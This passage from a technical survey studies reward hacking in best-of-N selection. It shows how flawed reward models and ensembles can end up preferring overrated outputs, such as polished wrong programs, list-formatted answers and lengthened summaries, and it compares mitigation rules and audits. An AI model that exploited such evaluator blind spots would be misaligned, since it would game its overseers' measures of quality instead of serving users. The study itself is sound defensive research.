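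To score 4, a correct answer needs an error of 3 and a wrong answer needs an error of 4. With normal errors, an error of 4 is 33 times rarer than an error of 3, so a score of 4 strongly favours the correct answer. The Laplace distribution decays exponentially, so the factor is 2.7 however high the score is. With the heavy-tailed t distribution, the factor shrinks toward 1 as scores rise, so a very high score becomes uninformative, and the best N is 11.

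The last row is the most damaging because accuracy ends far below that of a random answer, even though every error is normal with mean zero. When errors vary more for wrong answers than for right ones, wrong answers get nearly all of the extreme scores. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normal and their spread depends on true reward, best-of-N converges to the reward level where the spread is largest. If that level is low, a large N is worse than no selection.

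Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same conclusion by comparing the scores of correct and wrong answers directly. Going from one candidate to two helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. What happens at large N depends on which group has the higher extremes. If both groups' scores are normal, with means m_c and m_w and standard deviations s_c and s_w, accuracy first rises and then falls when m_c > m_w but s_w > s_c. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at around

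N* = exp[(m_c − m_w)² / (2 (s_w − s_c)²)].

N* is an approximate crossover point, not the best N, and it is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the means differ by 1, a difference in spread of 0.3 puts N* near 260, and a difference of 0.4 puts it near 23. Small errors in estimating the spread would therefore make N* a poor basis for choosing N.

Simulations by Gui and colleagues matched their theory. The simulations combined different error distributions with six levels of correlation between score and true reward, and ran selection up to N = 512. With independent errors, none of the normal or Laplace cases showed a reliable decline, while all 24 cases with clearly heavy tails did. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and made the later fall smaller, but did not prevent it. In a separate set with noisier scores for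 bad outputs, one evaluator ranked 83% of pairs correctly and still failed at large N, so higher correlation or pairwise accuracy may only postpone the decline.

Verifiers that only pass or fail an answer behave differently, because all passing answers tie and there are no extreme scores to find. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that returns a random passing answer and fails if no answer passes. It shows that false acceptances lower the system's accuracy by at most N times their average rate. If the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, the loss at N = 5 is at most 5 percentage points. At large N, accuracy approaches a ceiling and does not fall.

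### Results with real reward models

To measure how often real evaluators fail in this way, Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 responses per prompt from four 2024 language models on five tasks: two sets of hard questions, mathematics, instruction following, and the programming benchmark MBPP+. Thirteen reward models had scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

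The main measure is tail excess, the mean true reward of the top-scoring candidates (here, the top four of 32) minus the mean true reward of all candidates. A negative value means that the candidates the evaluator scored highest are worse than average. Six of the 65 combinations were negative, all on MBPP+.

| Reward model, on MBPP+ | Correctly ranked pairs | Tail excess | Best N | Loss in accuracy from best N to N = 32 |
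|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Four of the six reward models ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, so they were bad at judging these programs in general, and any selection with them did harm. Only Eurus showed a statistically supported rise followed by a fall. In this data, it was rare for an otherwise good ranking to have a hidden defect at the top, and more common for a reward model to be unable to judge the task.

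The wrong programs that these models rated highest were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to parse and to include a description of the function. This fits the earlier prediction that wrong programs can look ordinary, but it does not show that polish caused the high scores.

Gui and colleagues then tested whether an audit would have led to better settings. They split the prompts for each combination in half. If tail excess was negative in one half, they chose the N from 1 to 32 that worked best there; otherwise they kept N = 32. They measured the result on the other half, then repeated the process with the halves swapped. In 9 of the 130 trials, the N that worked best in one half gave a statistically supported gain over N = 32 in the other. They used AUC to test how well three measures predicted those nine trials. AUC is the probability that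 a measure ranks a randomly chosen trial from the nine above a randomly chosen trial from the rest, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954–0.998 |
| Share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.972 | 0.927–0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores, without labels | 0.355 | 0.133–0.589 |

Tail excess was no better than ordinary ranking accuracy within the margin of error, as expected if most of the failures came from generally poor rankings. The advantage of tail excess is that it relates directly to V and to a particular range of N. The spread of the scores alone was useless here. That is a reason for caution about controllers that have no labels at runtime, although score spread is only one label-free measure.

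Compared with always using N = 32, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.0085 over the 65 combinations. Nearly all of that came from the six negative combinations, all on MBPP+, where the average gain was 0.092. Tuned soft selection did almost as well, gaining 0.0068 overall and 0.092 on those six. Switching off reward-model selection in those six cases would have captured most of the benefit.

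The width of the top band should be chosen carefully, and the top 1/N roughly matches what best-of-N uses. In the worked example, the top 2% is 0.49 below average, but the top eighth is 0.08 above it because the good candidates just below the defect outweigh the bad ones. The rule used by Gui and colleagues would have left N at 32, where V is 0.56 against a peak of 0.77. The fall in V would have been visible in the same 32 candidates, so an auditor should compute the curve of V as well as the tail excess.

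An audit also applies only to the system it measured. On MBPP+, the tail excess for Eurus was +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five reward models in the table, the sign of the tail excess also depended on which model wrote the programs. Changing the base model can therefore make a useful evaluator harmful, and mixing programs from different models can hide both the benefit and the harm.

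The format of the evaluator's input can matter as much. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. None of the four showed a supported decline when the question and answer were presented normally. When they gave the Tulu 3 8B reward model only the answer, presented as if a user had written it, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 0.060 at N = 256. Keeping the usual roles but replacing the question with a placeholder produced no supported decline. Missing information alone therefore does not explain the failure, and the changed format may have contributed. A developer who changes the template should repeat the audit.

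### How much data the audit needs

A developer who chooses N from a measured curve is selecting by noisy scores, so the winner's curse applies to the chosen N too. Separate confidence intervals for each N don't account for this selection. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, therefore argue for a confidence band that covers every N at once, so that the conclusion holds whichever N the developer picks after seeing the curve.

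Such a band requires many more answers than an estimate of the curve alone. For 100 questions and N up to 64, drawing 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in total, gives an unbiased estimate of the whole curve. To guarantee every point to within about 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, a standard design needs 192,000 answers, while the paper's own method needed 79,133. That method needs fewer because it visits every question in every round, which removes the variation due to which questions are drawn. This variation accounts for about three quarters of the variance at N = 64. The saving holds only for a fixed list of questions, because estimating a deployed system's accuracy on new prompts brings the variation back.

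Human labelling is more realistic than it might seem from the number of generated answers, because tracking the winner's quality as N grows requires labels only for the winners. Along a sequence of candidates, the winner changes only when a new candidate scores higher than all earlier ones. In a sequence of 64 this happens about 4.7 times on average, so an auditor needs to check fewer than five answers per sequence. Computing tail excess takes more labels because it needs the other candidates too.

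The precision may also matter less than it seems. In the 185 sets of scored answers that Sarkar and Baichoo examined, the median curve came within about 3 points of its best value by N = 10. A developer who stops at N = 10 often loses little accuracy and avoids most of the range where rare errors cause harm.

No audit can certify an N larger than its pool. Gui and colleagues show that if only the top fraction d of the ranking is defective, V(N) changes by at most 1 − (1 − d)^N of the full range of true reward. For a defect in the top 1 in 10,000, that is 0.3% at N = 32 and 63% at N = 10,000. A defect that rare would do little harm in a system that never draws more than 32 candidates, but a pool of 32 candidates per prompt could look perfect even if the evaluator fails completely at large N. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that accuracy with few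 samples generally cannot predict accuracy with many.

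## Ways to reduce selection pressure

If an audit shows that a system applies too much selection pressure, the developer can draw fewer candidates, favor high-scoring ones less strongly, lower the scores of doubtful ones, or ignore the scores. To illustrate these options, suppose the base model has written four candidates with proxy scores of 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-4 always returns the candidate that scored 0.95.

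### Drawing fewer candidates

The simplest control is a lower cap on N, which also saves money because the system generates and scores fewer candidates. A system that stopped after two of the four candidates, taken in random order, would return the top scorer half the time, the 0.60 candidate a third of the time and the 0.50 candidate otherwise. The drawback is that N determines both how strongly the scores affect the output and how many chances the base model has to write a good answer, so a low cap loses good answers along with overrated ones.

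Khalaf and colleagues propose a version with a random N, Best-of-Poisson. For each prompt, the system draws a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates k + 1 candidates and returns the highest scorer. The cost averages μ + 1 candidates but varies from prompt to prompt. Since μ can take any value from zero up, the developer can adjust the pressure smoothly, whereas N jumps from 1 to 2. The winner's quantile u has density

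(μu + 1) e^(μ(u − 1)),

which takes the place of N u^(N−1) in the audit's formula for V.

Randomizing N is meant to raise the proxy score efficiently. For a given KL divergence from the base model, the exponentially tilted distribution has the highest average proxy score. It multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(β × score) and rescales, but sampling from it exactly is impractical for a language model. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that Best-of-Poisson has a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted distribution at the same average score, provided that the scores are uniformly distributed, as quantiles are. This efficiency gives no protection when the scores are wrong. In their synthetic experiment, true reward under Best-of-Poisson rose and then collapsed, just as it did under best-of-N.

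### Choosing less sharply

Soft best-of-N, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, draws and scores N candidates as usual but then picks candidate i, with score s_i, with probability

e^(β s_i) / Σ_j e^(β s_j).

In the example, the top-scoring candidate's probability is 0.96 at β = 10 and 0.47 at β = 2. The method takes the same amount of compute as best-of-N. If β stays fixed while N grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted one and the pressure levels off. The paper proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the remaining KL gap is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.01 nats takes about 140 candidates at β = 2 and about 550,000 at β = 10. When β is high, raising N may therefore still increase the pressure at realistic values of N.

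The right β also depends on the evaluator's scale. If a developer switches to an evaluator whose scores are five times as spread out, β = 2 selects as sharply as β = 10 did before. Converting scores to quantiles avoids this.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a different team from the one behind R2M, designed a rule that limits large changes in probability more strictly. InferenceTimePessimism aims for the distribution that maximizes the average proxy score minus γ times the chi-squared divergence from the base model. That divergence is half the average, over the base model's answers, of

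(probability after selection / probability under the base model − 1)².

A larger γ means gentler selection. (The paper's symbol for it is β, which runs in the opposite direction to selection sharpness.) The solution multiplies the base probability of an answer with score s by max(0, (s − τ)/γ), where the threshold τ makes these weights average 1. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N candidates, score them and compute τ from the scores.
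2. Draw N fresh candidates and go through them in order.
3. Accept each with probability max(0, s − τ)/(S − τ), where S is the highest possible score, and return the first one accepted.
4. If none passes, return one more fresh draw, whatever its score.

Linear weights favor the highest-scoring answers much less strongly than exponential weights do. With γ = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as under the base model. A KL penalty of the same strength gives exponential weights with β = 10, which can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely. Sampling from the linear weights also takes fewer candidates, roughly proportional to 1/γ, whereas rejection sampling from the exponential weights can need e^(1/γ).

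For the four candidates, γ = 0.2 gives a τ of about 0.42 and target probabilities of 0.67 for the top scorer, 0.23 and 0.10 for the next two, and zero for the last. If γ equals the mean score, 0.5625, then τ is zero and the weights are proportional to the scores, so the top scorer's target probability is 0.42. One pass through only these four would return the top scorer 48% of the time, because each of the others has just one chance.

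*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) gives the rule in this proportional form, which is only a special case. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so adding 1 to all four should not change the weights. But it would cut the top scorer's share from 0.42 to 0.31 under proportional weights. In the exact rule, τ also rises by 1, so the weights stay the same.

The conference summary of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* says the method needs essentially the same amount of computation as best-of-N. The steps above can use twice as many candidates, but the experiments reused the first N for the second pass. The experiments also changed the last step, returning the best-of-N winner if no candidate passed. This fallback applies full selection pressure exactly when the cautious rule has found nothing. Huang and colleagues consider it reasonable because it happens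 mainly at small N, where best-of-N does little harm, but they also blame it for a small dip in their results.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler rule. The system draws N candidates, keeps the ⌈N/M⌉ with the highest scores, and picks one of those at random. With M = 2, the 0.60 and 0.95 candidates each have probability 0.5. No answer can become more than M times as likely as under the base model, however large N is. When N ≤ M, the rule is the same as best-of-N. It uses only the order of the scores, so their scale does not matter, and it needs no more compute than best-of-N.

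### Penalizing candidates or ignoring the scores

A penalty changes the ranking itself. The system returns the candidate with the highest value of

score − λ × uncertainty.

Suppose the uncertainty estimate is 0.5 for the top scorer and 0.1 for the others. At λ = 1 the adjusted scores are 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45, so the 0.60 candidate wins. It overtakes the top scorer when λ rises above 0.875. As the first section's example showed, a penalty doesn't change which candidate wins when the uncertainty estimate is the same for all of them.

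The added computation depends on how uncertainty is estimated. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the error of a small network that predicts the reward model's hidden states, which adds about as much computation as the scoring. They tested this on grade-school mathematics problems with up to 512 candidates from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, after putting scores and uncertainties on a common scale. Their table covers weights from 0 (score alone) to 1 (uncertainty alone), so a weight of m corresponds to λ = m/(1 − m).

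| Weight on uncertainty | Equivalent λ | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | Score ignored | 81.3% | 79.8% |

A strong uncertainty penalty removed most of the decline at large N. But selecting by the uncertainty estimate alone, without the reward model, did almost as well as the best mixture of the two. This suggests the estimate was acting largely as a better evaluator in this test, which weakens the evidence that the penalty corrected the reward model's particular mistakes.

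The most drastic control is to return an unselected sample from the base model, which is equivalent to β = 0. Expected true reward is then the base model's average. If the system decides to do this before generating, it needs only one candidate and no evaluator, so this option also uses the least compute. Falling back to an unselected sample on a random share of prompts gives a weighted average of the selected and unselected results, which cannot beat the better of the two. Fallback therefore helps only if the system can identify the prompts on which selection does harm. Declining to answer or calling a stronger judge is a different kind of response because it replaces the selection instead of weakening it.

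The table below gives the probability that each rule returns each of the four candidates. In the Best-of-Poisson row, any draw of more than four candidates counts as four.

| Rule | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cap at N = 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Soft best-of-N, β = 10 | <0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
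| Soft best-of-N, β = 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared target, γ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Chi-squared target, γ = 0.5625 (proportional to score) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Random choice from the top half, M = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unselected sample | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Why the right pressure depends on the evaluator's error

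Huang and colleagues analyse one prompt x at a time. They measure the evaluator's error by

ε²(x) = the average of (proxy score − true reward)² over the base model's answers to x.

Regret is the shortfall in expected true reward between the system's output and a better distribution of answers that one would like to match. A second quantity, the coverage C, is larger when those better answers are rarer under the base model. It is the average of (probability under the better distribution / probability under the base model) over answers from the better distribution. If the goal is to return only correct answers, and one base-model answer in 16 is correct, then C = 16.

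Their first result is a limit on every selection method. For any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, some combination of true reward and evaluator with error ε(x) leaves a regret of at least

¼ · √(C · ε²(x)).

With C = 16 and ε = 0.1, the bound on regret is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With C = 100, it is 0.25. More sampling cannot remove this loss because the evaluator lacks the necessary information. But the bound describes the worst case, and regret on a typical prompt may be much lower.

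For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that once N is large enough, regret is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

The first term falls as N grows, because the system is more likely to draw a good answer. The second rises, and in some cases best-of-N provably loses about that much. To see why, suppose that the evaluator is accurate except on 1% of the base model's answers, which it overrates by 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so ε is only 0.05. If the overrated answers outscore all the others, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, and the loss can then be nearly 0.5.

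The best N balances the two terms and is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). Even at that N, the worst-case regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). If the error falls by a factor of eight, best-of-N's worst-case regret falls by a factor of about four, while the general limit falls by a factor of eight.

InferenceTimePessimism closes this gap. Once N is larger than roughly 1/γ, its regret is at most a constant times

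√(C · ε²) + γC + ε²/γ,

and N no longer appears. The reason is the cap on how much more likely an answer can become. In the example with 1% overrated answers, γ = 0.1 keeps their share of the output below 11% even with unlimited sampling, whereas best-of-1,000 returns one almost every time. Strictly, the guarantee is a floor. Huang and colleagues note that if the method starts out better than the bound, its results can still decline with N, but never below the floor.

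The best γ is about ε/√C, which reduces the regret to within a constant factor of the general limit. If the evaluator's error on a prompt is four times as large, the best γ is also four times as large. For best-of-N, an eightfold increase in error cuts the best N to about a quarter. A system cannot observe ε(x) at runtime, because computing it requires the true rewards of the base model's answers to that prompt. An audit gives only an average over past prompts, so the system must use a reliability signal instead.

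The signal should also measure the evaluator's error, not just the prompt's difficulty. A hard prompt calls for more search because good answers are rarer, but also for less because the evaluator is probably less accurate. If C and ε are both four times as large, the best N hardly changes.

### Does best-of-N need replacing?

Huang and colleagues' experiments give only partial support for replacing best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question, using several small language models, and scored them with four reward models. They compared InferenceTimePessimism at its best γ with best-of-N at N = 8,192. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones. With Mistral 7B as the base model, accuracy changed by the following percentages relative to the base model's accuracy.

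| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | +4% | −12% | +10% | −20% |
| Gemma, 2B | +25% | +22% | +46% | +47% |
| Llama, 3B | +57% | +58% | +130% | +133% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +53% | +64% | +91% | +102% |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism turned a clear loss into a small gain. With ArmoRM, it reduced the benefit somewhat, although on MATH that difference is within the margin of error. A small enough γ would reproduce best-of-N's choice, so the experiment presumably did not include values that small.

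The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned γ but left N at 8,192. They acknowledge that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well. They attribute this to the tasks having only right and wrong answers, a case in which their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. Sriraman and Block conclude from the same results that optimally tuned best-of-N mostly did better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Block is an author of both papers, so the second reading is partly a revision of Block's own earlier position.

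Sriraman and Block also question the goal. Where answers are not simply right or wrong, developers often measure win rate, the probability that an output beats a reference answer, with ties counting half. In their main analysis the reference is a fresh sample from the base model. They measure the evaluator's error as the rate at which it misorders two base-model answers, ε_pw. Best-of-N's regret in win rate is then at most a constant times

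N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + (a term for good answers too rare for N samples to find).

If N is well chosen, no selection method can provably beat best-of-N in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. But the first term of the best-of-N bound still grows with N, so the method can still lead to reward hacking. An alternative is to choose at random from the top 1/M of the scores. This replaces N with M in that term, removes the logarithm and adds only 1/N, so drawing more samples does not weaken the guarantee.

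Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule's regret in win rate, even at the best γ, can be arbitrarily many times larger than that of their own rule at the best M. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result, which concerns expected reward. Win rate ignores how much worse one answer is than another, so an answer that deletes a user's files loses one comparison, the same as an answer that is slightly too long. That may be acceptable for ranking chat responses, but where a few outputs can be disastrous, expected reward is the better goal and the case for pessimism is stronger. Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical, and M still needs tuning. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where nobody needs a guarantee that holds as N grows.

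Yu and colleagues object that the chi-squared rule is too cautious because it holds back every unusual answer equally, including those that are unusual because they are good. They prefer a separate penalty for each candidate. Huang and colleagues concede that their rule may be overly conservative when the evaluator already underestimates true reward. Hsu and colleagues, whose paper shares no authors with the other three, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the scores for each prompt. In their analysis, caution wastes computation when very few candidates score near the maximum and is worthwhile when many do.

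The choice of rule may matter less than the rule's setting. In the previous section's invented example, true reward rises with score up to the 98th percentile and then drops to 0.2. The table below applies four rules to the evaluator in that example, using quantiles as scores and assuming a large pool of candidates for the last three. The largest boost is the greatest factor by which a rule multiplies any answer's probability.

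| Rule | Best setting | Largest boost | True reward | True reward if the largest boost is 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 5 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Soft best-of-N | β ≈ 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chi-squared | γ ≈ 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 4 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The four rules perform within 0.03 of one another at their best settings. When the largest boost is 64, all of them do much worse than an unselected answer, which averages 0.69, and the two rules with guarantees against large N do worst.

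## Disagreement among several evaluators

The best selection pressure for a prompt depends on how large the evaluator's errors are on that prompt, which a running system cannot observe. A common substitute is to score each candidate with several evaluators (an ensemble) and measure how much their scores differ. If the scores differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because the evaluators may share a mistake.

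### Building an ensemble

The simplest way to get several reward models is to fine-tune one pretrained language model several times on the same comparisons, with a different random seed each time. The seed sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. Another way is to also repeat pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns from general text, but this takes more compute.

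Other designs share most of the network. A reward model has a large body, which turns text into hidden states, and a small head, which turns hidden states into a score. Several heads can share one body. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead keeps the body's original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights for each member.

A Bayesian last layer has one head and treats its weights as uncertain. If z is the hidden state for an answer, the uncertainty of its score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H summarizes how the hidden states of paired answers differed in training. This uncertainty is large when z points in a direction along which the training pairs differed little. It is therefore close to a measure of distance from the training data, unlike disagreement between separate models, which can rise even as that distance falls.

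With LLM judges there is usually nothing to train. The developer picks models from different companies, or gives one model several prompts.

### Combining the scores

Developers mostly combine several evaluators' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − λ × variance, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
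| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.005 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.5, 1.0, 3.2, 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.335 | 1.53 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.005 | 3.00 |

Using the first or third evaluator alone would return B. Averaging the scores ranks B below C but above A. Taking the minimum score ranks B last, as does the variance penalty for any λ above 0.15.

C wins under every rule. If all four evaluators overrate some feature of C by 1.5 points, C's true reward is only 1.5, and A is the better answer. No value of λ can correct this, because A and C have the same variance.

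The minimum and the variance also require the evaluators to share a zero point, but reward models trained on comparisons may not share one. If the second evaluator scored everything on this prompt 2 points higher, its ranking of the candidates would stay the same. But the variances of A and B would become 0.855 and 0.885, so the disagreement about B would no longer stand out.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and warns that developers often overlook the problem. The mean does not need the correction, because a constant shift moves every candidate's mean equally.

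### Early tests with reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters, the main proxy reward models had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the true reward. At N = 12,500, all three rules for combining the reward models' scores beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

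Much of this gain came from averaging the evaluators' scores, which improves the evaluation even when their disagreement is ignored. The evidence for using disagreement comes from comparing the rules for combining scores. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell when the policy was optimized against the mean, but not when the rule was the minimum or included a variance penalty.

In the reinforcement-learning runs with noisy labels, training against the mean raised the variance among the five models about 2.5-fold, while training with the penalty raised it by only about 20%. Without a penalty, optimization therefore moved toward outputs on which the evaluators disagreed.

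However, the setup favored ensembles. The labels came from a gold model, with some flipped at random, so the data contained no human bias for all five members to learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, which determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built ensembles of five whose members differed in either pretraining or fine-tuning seed.

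The table shows the win rate of outputs selected using 3-billion-parameter reward models against an ordinary base-model output. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences determined which output won.

| Evaluator and rule | Summaries, best-of-64 | Assistant answers, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
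| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean − standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Here the plain mean did best, and penalizing disagreement did not help, except with smaller reward models on summaries, where the cautious rules did slightly better. When a separate language model that had not seen the preference data evaluated the outputs, ensembles with varied pretraining again did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant answers.

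Varied pretraining helped because reward models with the same pretraining share errors. When one 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above an average summary. The gap was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. An ensemble of models with the same pretraining therefore retains some of the error that inflated the winner's score.

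Even the more varied ensembles failed to stop several kinds of reward hacking in reinforcement learning. About half of the assistant answers were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. In each case, all the ensemble members rewarded the change.

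Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. These shared errors can also matter in runtime selection, for example if every evaluator overrates lists. If a base model writes lists 8% of the time, best-of-32 will have at least one list to choose from on 93% of prompts.

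### One formula for the three rules

The variance penalty looks like an arbitrary choice, with a λ that someone has to tune. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it, along with the mean and the minimum, from one principle. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their evaluator outputs a probability distribution over an answer's possible rewards, which an ensemble can approximate by giving each member's score equal weight. They then imagine an adversary who shifts this distribution toward low rewards but pays a cost in KL divergence for doing so. Written with selection sharpness β, whose reciprocal the paper uses, the pessimistic score is

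−(1/β) × log(average of e^(−β × reward)),

where the average is over the distribution. As β approaches 0, the score approaches the mean, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the minimum. For a normal distribution it equals the mean minus (β/2) × variance, so λ = β/2.

On this account, the penalty should be larger when selection is sharper. This conclusion depends on using the same coefficient for the adversary's cost and the KL penalty in training. Hahami and colleagues do so for simplicity but note that the two need not be equal.

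The normal approximation is much less accurate for candidate B at β = 10 than at β = 1. At β = 1, the exact formula gives B a score of 1.65 and the variance penalty gives 1.53. At β = 10, the exact score is 1.11, but the variance penalty gives −4.48, far below any of the four evaluators' scores.

The formula does not by itself establish that uncertainty should lower a score. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper instead adds (β/2) × variance for a normal distribution. The argument for lowering the score assumes an adversary, which seems reasonable when selection favors overrated answers. The paper is theoretical and tests none of this on a real system.

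Small ensembles measure variance badly. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at about 71% for five members with normally distributed scores. By the same formula, reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. Penalizing disagreement therefore creates its own winner's curse, because selection favors candidates whose measured disagreement happened to be too low.

### Cheaper designs and the cost at runtime

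Five separate reward models need about five times the memory and scoring time of one, though generating candidates takes the same amount of compute. One larger model might be a better use of the extra resources. In the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining won 85.0% of summary comparisons, against 85.3% for one 3-billion-parameter model. Five 220-million-parameter models won 72.1%, against 79.2% for a single 770-million-parameter model. On assistant answers, the five 770-million-parameter models did slightly better than the 3-billion-parameter model, at 79.2% against 77.9%.

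Separate heads on a shared body need little more compute than one reward model, since the body processes each answer once. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trained three linear heads together with their shared body and used the minimum score. In reinforcement learning, this gave gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models. The paper did not test runtime selection.

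Heads that read the same hidden states may not be able to disagree much. Ahmed and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the actual error. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles countered reward hacking better than separate linear heads did. LoRA members share the body's weights, which saves memory, but each member normally needs its own pass through the network. A Bayesian last layer needs one pass and a small matrix calculation.

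*RewardUQ* compared these designs on standard preference pairs, using models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two answers do not overlap. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble of small neural-network heads beat it on one training set. The starting model mattered more than the design. Designs with a frozen body did much better when that body came from an existing reward model than from a general language model.

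These results are about ordinary pairs of answers. A runtime signal has to work on the answers that score highest among many candidates, and overrated answers are much more common there.

### Learning how much to trust each evaluator

A developer with some labelled examples can learn how much weight each evaluator deserves. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this with a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", or SLOP. Its members can be reward models or ordinary language models, which score an answer by the log-probability they assign to its text. For members with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the pool ranks candidates by

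ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … − s₁.

Member 1 is the base model. The last term corrects for the base model's influence on which answers were generated. The system either returns the highest-scoring answer or samples one as in soft best-of-N. The developer sets the weights ω by drawing candidates for a small set of prompts, obtaining their true rewards, and adjusting the weights step by step to raise the expected true reward. The weights then stay fixed for all later prompts.

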